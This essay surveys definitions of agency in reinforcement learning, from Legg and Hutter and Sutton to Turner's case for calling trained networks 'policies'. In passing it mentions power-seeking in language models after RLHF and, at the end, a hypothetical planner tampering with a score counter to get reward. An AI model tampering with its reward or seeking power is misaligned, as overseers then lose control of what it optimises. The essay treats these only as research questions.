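The history-to-action definition is much older than Abel's papers. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) define an agent as a function that gives action probabilities for each history, without specifying how the agent produces them. They wanted a measure of intelligence that applied to any machine, so they couldn't assume a particular design. They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

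Their examples include an agent that chooses between 0 and 1 by tossing a coin, and another that follows a timetable: 0 for the first 100 cycles, 1 until cycle 5,000, and coin tosses after that. In their example environment the reward equals the action, so the timetable agent earns nothing at first but catches up with the coin tosser's expected total at around cycle 200. Someone who saw only its rewards might think it had discovered the better action, but it would have switched after cycle 100 whatever it received.

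Legg and Hutter need a goal to measure success against, so they have the environment send the agent a reward. They reject building the goal into the agent, because that would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in language, because that would exclude animals such as dogs. In a narrow sense, every agent has the same goal, to get as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns it. The framework treats the coin tosser as an agent and gives it a score, although the coin tosser doesn't pursue this goal in any ordinary sense.

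Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the most accurate framework would have a third part, a goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they include the goal system in the environment. They don't put it under the agent's control because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever. Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent for much the same reason.

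*The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) goes further and proposes what an agent contains. The model is meant to suit psychology, economics, control theory and neuroscience as well as artificial intelligence. It has four main components. Perception condenses past observations and actions into a summary, the "subjective state". A reactive policy maps this state to an action, and a value function estimates the total reward to come. A transition model predicts which states would follow from various actions, so the agent can compare possible outcomes without trying the actions. Sutton calls this planning.

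Sutton prefers "agent" to "decision maker" here because it "connotes autonomy and purposiveness". This is a stronger reason than the textbook's, which was that he and Barto wanted terms for a wider audience. These connotations also fit Sutton's model better than they fit the history-to-action definition, since an agent with a value function and a transition model can at least compare the likely results of its actions.

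Few programs have all four components. "Stay after a win, switch after a loss" has a state and a policy but no value function. "Choose the better average" estimates values but has no transition model, and neither does Q-learning. Sutton's own Dyna programs had one, but a program may keep only its perception and policy after training.

Sutton acknowledges that a single agent rarely has all four components in fully developed form. Sutton's model is better understood as a description of a complete design, because most reinforcement learning programs would not be agents if all four were required. Textbooks don't require all four either. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for example, lists a policy and a value function among the elements of a reinforcement learning system but calls a model of the environment optional.

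### Has the field neglected agents?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that researchers focus on modelling environments rather than agents, and that they treat learning as a search that ends when it finds a solution. The third dogma is the reward hypothesis. They point out that the MDP is a standard mathematical model of an environment, but that agents have no equally clear standard model. Q-learning doesn't qualify because it is one particular algorithm, not a general account of what an agent is.

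The history-to-action definition is a less useful model of agents than an MDP is of environments. An MDP excludes environments in which earlier history still affects what happens next once the state is known. Researchers can prove a great deal from this restriction, including that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is a fixed rule from states to actions. The definition of an agent excludes almost nothing, so very little follows from it. Bounded agents are a more promising model because finite memory is a real restriction. Sutton's model is also more informative, though he describes its components only in general terms.

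I would therefore accept the claim that there is no standard model of an agent comparable to the MDP.

The claim that researchers neglect agents is harder to judge, because Abel and colleagues support it with examples, such as the many named variants of the MDP, rather than a survey of published research. They also acknowledge that several models of agents have appeared recently and agree on many points.

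Their complaint about learning accurately describes the common practice of freezing a network before scoring it. This practice is reasonable for a single finite MDP, because a fixed optimal policy exists and a program that has found it gains nothing by searching further. That reasoning assumes that the environment's probabilities and rewards don't change over time, as *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) states explicitly. In the grid world with ten versions they do change, and a program that stops learning loses reward. Researchers therefore can't determine whether learning should end without considering the environment.

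Researchers had also studied endless learning. In 1990, Sutton tested how Dyna adapted to a blocked maze, and Abel and colleagues themselves cite work on continual reinforcement learning from 1994 onwards. By 2020 the field was large enough to review. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies its problems by what changes in the environment and what drives the change. "Dogma" is too strong a word for a habit with this many exceptions, and Abel and colleagues concede that it sounds more negative than they intend.

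They suggest treating learning as adaptation instead. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that this leaves "adaptation" without a concrete definition. The earlier paper on continual learning does define an agent that never stops searching, but such an agent need not improve. Suppose the left lever pays 80% of the time and the right lever 20%. An agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss will, from its second pull onwards, choose the left lever 80% of the time and win 68% of the time on average. It never stops switching, but it does no better after a million pulls.

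Hamidi and Deacon take their own account of adaptation from evolution. Alongside the usual optimisation, they want a search that has no fixed objective, keeps producing new variants and retains those that meet a minimum standard. Evolution has found several ways to fly, for example, and none of them had to be the best. A two-armed bandit offers little scope for this kind of search because it has only two levers. The search is better suited to problems where the designer can't list the possible solutions in advance.

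## Whether having a reward and a boundary amounts to agency

Under the history-to-action definition, a rule that tosses a coin is an agent. People outside reinforcement learning usually mean more than that by the word. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They divide it into four conditions, which they take largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues:

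- The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
- It is the source of its own actions.
- It has a goal, or some other norm for its dealings with the environment.
- It adapts what it does in order to pursue that goal.

A system must meet all of these conditions to have agency. A reinforcement learning problem seems to meet two of them, because the interface marks a boundary and the reward looks like a goal. But a designer specifies both the interface and the reward, and it isn't obvious that specifying them gives the system a goal of its own.

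### A rock, two thermostats and a trained policy

Abel and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question of whether a thermostat or a rock rolling down a hill has agency. They add a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. The table shows how the four conditions apply to these systems and to the trained policy of the can-collecting robot, which searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low.

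| System | Boundary | Source of its actions | Goal | Adaptive pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock rolling downhill | its surface | no, gravity and the slope move it | "reach the bottom" fits what it does | no |
| Working thermostat | its casing, or the casing and the heater | partly: it switches the heater, but a person sets the dial | keep the room at the chosen temperature | responds to the temperature, by a fixed rule |
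| Thermostat stuck at 20 degrees | the same | partly: it still sends the signal | "set the room to 20 degrees" fits what it does | no, its output never changes |
| Trained policy | the network, or the whole robot | partly: it selects the actions, but training fixed how | a high return, if the training reward counts as its goal | responds to the battery, by a fixed rule |

A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees gives perfect results for an owner who happens to want 20 degrees, so success alone can't establish agency. A working thermostat and a trained policy are harder to classify, for similar reasons. Both respond to what they sense, but people or a training process fixed the rule they follow, and their goal came from outside. Someone who accepts that the thermostat is an agent has little reason to deny that the policy is one.

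### The argument for frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues leave the doubtful entries open and argue that settling them requires first choosing a reference frame, which consists of a boundary, a set of causal variables, a standard for meaningful goal pursuit and a standard for what counts as adaptation. Their argument has a premise for each condition.

The first premise is that most systems have several plausible boundaries. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is holding may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Jiang showed that moving the boundary can change which policy is optimal.

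Abel and colleagues hold that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on how one models causes. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, even if one describes falling as the wall's action. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, seems clearly to be the source of its own motion. For borderline cases, they rely on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which gives a method for finding agents in a causal model. Whether the method finds an agent can depend on the choice of variables.

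The premise about goals is that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. One could say a rock's goal is to roll downhill, or to convince everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a principle that separates them from meaningful ones.

The premise about adaptation goes back to the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The robot's policy outputs a different action when the battery runs low, so it adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule for choosing actions has to change.

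Abel and colleagues then conclude that agency depends on a frame because its conditions do. This implies that anyone who judges a system's agency has chosen a frame, perhaps without noticing. But a different frame would not necessarily change the verdict for every system, since a system might fail one of the conditions in every reasonable frame and so lack agency in all of them. The premises about causes and adaptation also concern some or many systems rather than all.

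A more basic objection is that some frames may be better than others, even if a frame is always needed. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but that doesn't mean the train has whatever speed one likes. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also ask how to choose well, and suggest that researchers could compare frames by their power to predict or explain. This is in the spirit of Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having beliefs and desires when this is useful.

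This principle would distinguish the two thermostats. If we describe the working thermostat as trying to keep the room at the chosen temperature, we can correctly predict that it will run the heater for longer when someone turns the dial to 23. Describing the stuck thermostat as trying to set the room to 20 degrees adds nothing to what we can predict from knowing that its output never changes. If choosing frames this way works in general, the choice isn't arbitrary.

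One can also object that choosing a boundary only picks out the subject under discussion. A person and a person with a stick are different things, so different answers about them don't conflict. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that the boundary may be a special case, and reply that their argument also rests on the other three conditions. That reply is fair, but the premises about causes, goals and adaptation then have to support the conclusion.

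Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a formal proof that agency depends on one to future work.

### Which goals a reward can express

A reward ought to help a system meet the goal condition for agency. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Murphy notes that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that any goal can be written as a reward, not that a system trained on a reward has a goal.

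Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as preferences between histories. Because outcomes are uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the preferences favour one or are indifferent. Someone may like apples and bananas equally, but may not regard two options as impossible to compare, as some philosophers regard justice and mercy.
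2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if an apple is better than a banana, then a coin flip between an apple and chocolate is better than the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ, a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on the step.

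The first four axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They hold exactly when there is a utility function u that gives each history a number, such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher average utility. This already provides a kind of reward, since each step can be rewarded by the amount it adds to utility. But computing that reward may require the whole history so far.

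A Markov reward depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The utility of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Returns follow the same pattern, except that here γ can vary from step to step.

Even a simple goal can break the fifth axiom. Suppose someone wants a robot to alternate between left and right, and the reward can depend only on the current action. After a left, right must be better, which by the formula requires u(right) to be greater than u(left). After a right, left must be better, which requires the opposite. No Markov reward meets both requirements. The designer can fix this by adding the previous action to the observation, so that the reward can be 1 for a change and 0 for a repeat.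 *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows more generally that some tasks have no Markov reward in some environments. It also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

Goals that include a limit can break the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service whose average safety score is at least 0. Its options have these scores:

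| Driving style | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | −1 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1 |

The company prefers moderate to fast, because fast driving breaks the limit. Suppose a coin flip decides on each trip whether the taxi drives cautiously instead. Mixing fast with cautious gives an average speed of 1.5 and an average safety score of 0. Mixing moderate with cautious gives 0.5 for each. Both mixtures stay within the limit, so the company now prefers the faster one, even though the coin flip added the same chance of cautious driving to both options. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this kind can violate the continuity axiom too.

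Aversion to risk causes a different problem. Suppose a program first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. Always taking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, averaging 1.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which a designer who dislikes variation enough will prefer. The best second choice then depends on the first reward, and a Markov reward can't express this unless the observation includes that first reward.

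In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues conclude that a reward can encode only goals whose outcomes are all comparable and share a common measure. This restriction is mild for tasks like collecting cans or winning at backgammon, but it would be serious for an attempt to write down everything a person cares about. Bowling and colleagues point out, though, that people's erratic choices don't by themselves refute the reward hypothesis, because having a goal is different from pursuing it well.

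Bowling and colleagues' result applies whether the preferences belong to the agent or to its designer, so the existence of a suitable reward doesn't establish whose goal it expresses. The can-collecting robot's rewards, for example, express what the people in the office want.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward from a system's observed behaviour, which might reveal the system's own goal. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng described a basic difficulty with it around 2000. A reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal.

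Excluding the zero reward doesn't solve the problem. For any policy that always takes the same action in a given state, one can define a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others. The policy earns the maximum at every step, so it is optimal. Under this reward, the stuck thermostat's goal is to send the signal it always sends. Less contrived rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. For example, the robot's two rules remain optimal if all its rewards double, or if the penalty for a rescue rises from 3 to 30.

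Researchers therefore add a principle for choosing among rewards. One option is to prefer simple rewards, although simplicity alone would favour the zero reward. The standard approach uses maximum entropy, which roughly means assuming behaviour is as random as the observed choices allow. Abel and colleagues treat any such principle as part of a reference frame.

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues doesn't remove this difficulty. Preferences that satisfy their axioms determine the reward, apart from its scale, but these preferences cover every lottery over histories, including histories the system will never encounter. Behaviour in a single environment reveals only a small part of them. An observer can learn more by changing the environment and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

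### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

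Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten and lets the mouse discover this over repeated trials, the chances for left and right swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese will switch to the left. It will also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

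The experimenter can then test what the mouse values for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which indicates that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's choice have no effect on its position. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, its earlier responses depended on the consequences of its choices.

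Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. But real animals and trained networks don't always choose optimally. A system may fail to adapt because it learned badly or didn't notice the change, so failing the test is weaker evidence against agency than passing it is for agency.

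Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a working thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone modified the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent.

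They reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. A frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it doesn't change when its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. For example, in an office where searching finds nothing, the can-collecting robot would keep searching if its policy were fixed, but retraining it there would teach it to wait for people to bring cans.

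Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The thermostat is a less convincing example of this, because its engineers do the adapting, and one could just as well call them agents who built a tool. Training is a better example because the update rule responds to changed returns even if no person has noticed the change, although someone still has to run it.

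The test is harder to apply to a fixed rule with memory, such as "stay after a win, switch after a loss". On a gambling machine whose left lever pays 80% of the time and whose right lever pays 20%, this rule pulls left 80% of the time. If the levers swap probabilities, it will soon pull right 80% of the time, so its behaviour adapts to the effects of its actions. But the function from histories to actions has not changed. Whether the rule passes the test depends on whether "policy" means the choices it tends to make or the function that produces them.

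The choice of variables also affects which parts of a system count as agents. Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor-critic program in which the actor takes the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic adjusts its ratings to match the reward. A detailed causal model of this program contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, yet both are accurate. Abel and colleagues cite this work for frame-dependence, but Kenton and colleagues also reject one frame as mistaken. It makes the critic the only agent, which wrongly implies that the program does not act to influence the reward.

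*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines agency without regard to a system's origins. A machine qualifies if one can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about a partially observable problem that it is solving. A frozen policy could qualify if someone finds such an interpretation. However, the definition is very permissive, since even a machine without outputs can be interpreted as acting.

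### Butlin's case for minimal agency

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks a system's history can give it goals. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he looks for the most basic difference between agents and other things, leaving aside abilities such as reflection and emotion. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, in which actions come from learning. For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird eats some, finds them palatable and learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because learning connected it to that state, and did so because the state indicates red pellets.

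Butlin objects that this theory includes too many systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Its internal states came to indicate pandas, for instance, and it learned to output "panda" because they did. So it meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin thinks it has no goal. Having a function isn't enough for having a goal, since a heart has the function of pumping blood and is not an agent.

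AlexNet's training was supervised. It received the correct answer after each picture, and its own answer did not affect which picture came next. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect its later observations. To do well over an episode, it must learn to reach situations where high rewards are available. Butlin calls the resulting behaviour instrumental, meaning that the system produces an output because it contributes to success over the whole episode.

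For example, when the can-collecting robot's battery is low, Q-learning comes to favour recharging over waiting, although only waiting earns an immediate reward. Each update passes some of the credit for later rewards back to earlier actions, so the robot recharges because doing so makes later rewards possible.

Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are minimal agents, unlike systems trained by supervised learning. The robot's frozen policy could therefore be an agent on his account, because learning established the connection between a low battery and recharging, and that connection remains when learning stops. Kenton and colleagues would instead classify the policy as a product of an agent, because their criterion is whether its rules would change, and a frozen policy's rules would not.

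In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) distinguishes further forms of agency. He argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. Sutton's Dyna programs learn such a model, but a plain Q-learning program does not.

One reply to Butlin is that even minimal agency should require this kind of foresight. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property of an agent as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. A Q-learning table records how good each action is on average, including actions not taken, but not what situation would follow. On a strict reading of this requirement, the can-collecting robot would not be an agent even while it was learning.

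Another reply concerns the role of history. Suppose an engineer writes down the rules "search when high, recharge when low". This handwritten policy behaves exactly like the learned one, but only the learned one would meet Dretske's conditions. Dennett raised a similar objection to Dretske, asking why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin doesn't fully defend the learning requirement, but he accepts it partly because plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. He can also appeal to the view, held by many philosophers, that an organ's function depends on its evolutionary history. But the distinction doesn't matter for predicting what a policy will do, because the two policies will do the same things.

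Butlin's argument also covers fewer reinforcement learning systems than his conclusion suggests. A program with γ = 0 learns only which action earns the most reward immediately, so it can't learn to recharge for the sake of later searches. By his standard, it would be incapable of instrumental behaviour, even though it learns from rewards.

### Agency as a social relation

In *Agents without Agency* (AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2025), Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption that agency is a property of an individual system. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency arises when others treat something as an agent, which involves holding it accountable. People might praise or blame it, grant it the right to act, or expect it to fulfil obligations.

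Timaite and Castelle use a framework from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something and anticipating how others will react. Timaite and Castelle used the framework to assess six definitions of agents from the 1990s, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Wooldridge and Jennings. All six included some flexibility, but only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any element of accountability.

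In their view, language models are agents only for the people who treat them as agents. They cite a 2024 experiment by Fabian Anicker and Golo Flaßhoff in which some participants regarded a chatbot as agent-like and others did not. They suggest testing whether people treat such a product as an agent by asking users whether they would blame it for a failure, consider it answerable for its actions, or give it a gift and expect something in return. They also warn that companies benefit when the public accepts a product as an agent, because the company may then avoid blame for what it does.

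Timaite and Castelle's account resembles Abel and colleagues' view that agency is frame-dependent, because on both views a system can start or stop counting as an agent without itself changing. However, Abel and colleagues think an observer must choose standards before judging whether a system steers outcomes towards a goal. For Timaite and Castelle, agency consists in how people treat the system, so there is no further fact that the observer might get wrong.

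That makes it hard to explain how people can be mistaken about agency. If everyone in an office blames a stuck thermostat for being stubborn, it still cannot respond to the dial. An experimenter can investigate whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects, and does not need to ask who blames it. Timaite and Castelle might answer that such an experiment measures flexibility, which is only half of agency as they define it. Even so, a system can have or lack flexibility regardless of what people think.

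Something can also be an agent without being morally responsible for what it does. A baby reaching for a toy seems to pursue a goal, yet nobody thinks it should answer for the consequences. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada treats reinforcement learning algorithms as the basis of agency in artificial systems. He asks separately whether such an agent could be morally responsible, meaning that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate.

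Timaite and Castelle have a stronger case when the dispute is about liability. They point to self-driving cars, for which California has both granted and withdrawn permission to operate. Regulators there had to decide what the cars were allowed to do and who would be responsible for accidents. An experiment on a car's policy could inform those decisions by showing how the car responds to changed conditions, but it couldn't determine who should pay.

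## Whether a trained policy should be called an agent

People usually call a trained policy an agent before anyone has investigated how it selects its actions. Turner (2023) objects to this in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*. He believes most of the risk of human extinction from AI comes from systems that plan and pursue goals, and he wants to know which kinds of training produce them. If people call every policy trained with reinforcement learning an agent, they can easily assume without checking that reinforcement learning produces such systems.

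### Turner's case for "policy"

One of Turner's two arguments is that researchers did not study how different kinds of training shape a network and then reserve "agent" for the products of reinforcement learning. The early texts support him, because Kaelbling borrowed the word from robotics, and Sutton and Barto chose it for readability. Their usage is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning produces planners.

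Turner accepts that this doesn't make the name wrong, since a word can fit for reasons nobody had in mind. He also argues that "agent" suggests planning, goals and awareness of one's situation, so using it while investigating whether a policy has these features is like a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal". "Policy" doesn't imply any of them, because the word applies however the network computes its outputs. Turner would call the computation "agentic" if someone found, for example, that it searched three moves ahead for the actions leading to the most diamonds.

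He asks readers whether the same network design, such as a language model with 48 layers, would be more likely to plan internally after reinforcement learning or after learning to predict text from the web. In early 2022 he would have answered "reinforcement learning". He came to think that the word "agent" had led him to this answer, because he couldn't explain why one way of computing weight updates should produce planning and the other should not.

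Turner considers several possible reasons for calling a trained policy an agent and finds most of them weak. People use reinforcement learning for games and robots, which seem to call for autonomous action. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen behaviour that nobody could have demonstrated, such as a simulated robot's backflip. A policy's current behaviour often determines its later training data, which might favour strategies that unfold over time. He also mentions a study that reported more power-seeking in language models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, though he had only skimmed it. The brains of humans and other animals seem to learn in a similar way, and some humans pursue goals.

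Turner leans towards the view that reinforcement learning connects a network's existing abilities to the pursuit of goals, though he isn't certain. He therefore expects that some trained policies will deserve to be called agents, but he objects to using a name that implies they all do. He doubts that reinforcement learning is much more dangerous than other ways of updating weights, and says that a network trained only to predict text could also seek power, whatever people call it.

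It is hard to tell how often the word "agent" misleads anyone. Turner's main evidence is his own experience as a doctoral student. One commenter on LessWrong, the forum where his essay appeared, describes a meeting in Oxford where a student assumed that only reinforcement learning could produce agents, but the commenter wasn't sure that the word had caused this assumption. Turner had been using "policy" instead for about a month and reported no trouble making himself understood.

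### Keeping the word and correcting its associations

Another commenter leaned towards keeping the textbook term and explaining that a reinforcement learning agent need not plan ahead, and that many such agents are better thought of as bundles of reactions to situations. In this view, replacing a word that a whole field uses takes more effort than repeating this correction. Turner replied that readers can start using "policy" on their own without waiting for the field. That works for private thinking, but a writer who switches still has readers who learned "agent" from a textbook.

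A harsher critic called the proposal "needlessly pedantic and a losing fight", arguing that nobody asks biologists to give up their use of "matrix" because mathematicians use the word differently. The critic also pointed out that "policy" can't replace "agent" everywhere. A simulated football team whose eleven players all run copies of the same network has eleven agents but one policy. Turner answered that he was not demanding that the field change its terms. This is true, but the football example still shows that the two words mean different things, even in ordinary technical writing.

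Turner's preferred word, "policy", has associations of its own and is neutral mainly for people who know its formal definition. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, combines a network that suggests moves with a search through the positions those moves could lead to. The network is called the policy network, so a commenter asked whether Turner would call the whole combination a policy too. Someone else quoted a passage from Sutton and Barto's textbook that allows a policy to involve extensive computation such as a search, but also compares a policy to what psychologists call stimulus–response rules. A reader who takes "policy" to mean a set of reflexes will misunderstand AlphaZero, just as a reader who takes "agent" to mean a planner will misunderstand a two-row table.

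### A policy that nobody runs

The commenter Max H thinks that calling a policy an agent is a type error, the programmer's term for treating one kind of thing as another. A policy is a function. If there is an agent at all, it is the system that runs this function repeatedly, with its inputs and outputs connected to a real or simulated environment. Similarly, a program's source code does nothing until a computer executes it. When another participant objected that a sleeping person would then not be an agent, Max H replied that a sleeper, unlike a written description of a mind, has running processes and senses that can wake them.

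His distinction matches Kaelbling's usage, in which an agent has a behaviour, but conflicts with the definition that Abel and colleagues use, in which an agent is a function from histories to action probabilities. Whether it is an error to call a trained policy an agent therefore depends on the writer's definition.

The distinction also leaves Turner's main question open. Loading the can-collecting robot's two rules into a real robot produces a running system, but the rules still involve no planning. Another commenter made this objection, citing the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, and Max H agreed that a running system is not necessarily an agent. He thinks treating a system as an agent is often useful for predicting its outward behaviour, and suspects that the field's usage came from this. But such predictions don't establish what happens inside the policy.

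Another suggestion was to use "agent" only for the whole system that exists during training, which is close to Sutton and Barto's definition of the agent as the "learner and decision maker".

### Two definitions and their verdicts

A review posted under Turner's essay gives a more detailed defense of calling the learner an agent. The reviewer thinks Turner has a valid point but takes it too far, and that he never properly discusses what an agent is. The review offers two informal definitions of the term.

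An agent can be defined by how it works or by what it achieves. Under the first definition, an agent learns models of its environment, uses them to make plans to reach a goal, and carries out those plans. Under the second, an agent effectively pursues a particular goal in an unknown environment, so it must do well in any of a large variety of environments.

Under the first definition, the reviewer sees a much stronger case for calling the training procedure an agent than for calling the policy one. Training gathers information about the environment and produces the policy, which is the plan, and running the policy executes it. This argument works best for methods that learn an explicit model, and the reviewer concedes that it is less clear for methods that don't, such as Q-learning. The argument also stretches the word "plan". The rule "recharge when low" is a plan in the sense that it specifies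 in advance what to do, but nobody would say the robot makes a plan when it follows the rule.

The second definition gives a similar result. A learner that keeps updating can adapt to its surroundings, but a trained policy "can become completely ineffective in other environments". For example, the can-collecting robot following its two fixed rules would earn no reward in an office where searching never finds a can.

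The reviewer allows that a trained policy might count as an agent if it could learn during use through its memory, without any change to its weights. The reviewer also allows that a system that is still learning might not count, because its algorithm may cope badly with a changed environment. Training and use are usually separate phases, which weakens the case for calling the whole system an agent but doesn't eliminate it.

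A trained policy can fit one of the two definitions much better than the other. A policy that searched an internal model of chess for good moves would come close to meeting the first definition, though its model would no longer change. It would still be useless at everything except chess. Conversely, a large enough collection of reflexes might do well in many environments without planning in any of them. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of how a policy works internally and how general it is.

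### Does reinforcement learning favour goals?

One reply to Turner gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce goals more often than other training does. In supervised learning, the network receives detailed feedback on every output. In reinforcement learning, a reward often arrives only after many actions, with little indication of which ones helped. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, most moves earn nothing except a small penalty. The network therefore has more freedom in how it reaches the reward, but it has to learn steps that are useful only for what they lead to. The commenter thinks this makes internal representations of goals more likely to develop than they are in training to predict text, where constant feedback would quickly correct a goal that interfered with prediction.

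This mechanism is plausible but has not been shown by experiment, and it depends on how sparse the reward is, not on the method's name. Another comment shows why it is hard to classify methods by name. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model to make the preferred response in each pair more probable. Its objective has the same best solution as a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but people don't usually classify it as reinforcement learning. The commenter would be surprised if the two methods affected agency very differently. Someone else replied that direct preference optimisation should count as reinforcement learning if the model itself generates the pairs over several rounds.

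### What a reward does to a policy

Turner had made a related argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that, at least in policy-gradient methods, reward determines how the weights change after the policy has acted. He contrasts this with the common description of a trained policy as wanting reward or trying to maximise it.

In REINFORCE, the return scales the weight update that makes an action more or less likely. If a designer doubles every reward and halves the step size, each update stays the same. Two networks trained under these different settings, but with the same starting weights and random draws, will therefore finish with identical weights, and no one could tell by inspecting them which received the larger rewards. The example concerns only the size of the reward, but it illustrates that reward can affect a policy only through these updates to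 its weights.

Policies that earn the same return during training may work differently. In a can-collecting task, one network might have learned fixed reactions to particular scenes. A second might locate cans and plan routes to them, and a third might keep an estimate of its own reward and choose whatever raises it. The update rule strengthens all three if they take the same successful actions. Reward-based training therefore doesn't establish that a policy represents reward, let alone seeks it.

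Turner goes further and concludes that reward, properly understood, is not an optimisation target at all. The training algorithm does search for policies with a high expected return, because its designers built it to. The dispute is about whether the resulting policy also maximises reward when it runs, so the statement "reinforcement learning maximises reward" may be true only of the search.

The argument is hard to extend beyond methods that use reward only to adjust action probabilities, because other methods use estimates of reward to choose actions. Q-learning, for instance, picks the action with the highest estimated return. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, learns a model that predicts future rewards. Before each move, it searches through imagined sequences of moves for those with the best predicted results. Such a program maximises predicted reward as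 it runs, even after its weights have stopped changing.

But predicted reward can differ from actual reward. If a robot with a frozen Q-learning table moves to an office without cans, its entry for searching stays at about 16.9, so the robot keeps searching. A frozen planner with a learned reward model could make the same kind of mistake over many planned steps. Whether the planner would try to get reward by unintended means, such as tampering with a score counter, depends on what its model predicts about tampering, and the model may have learned nothing about that.

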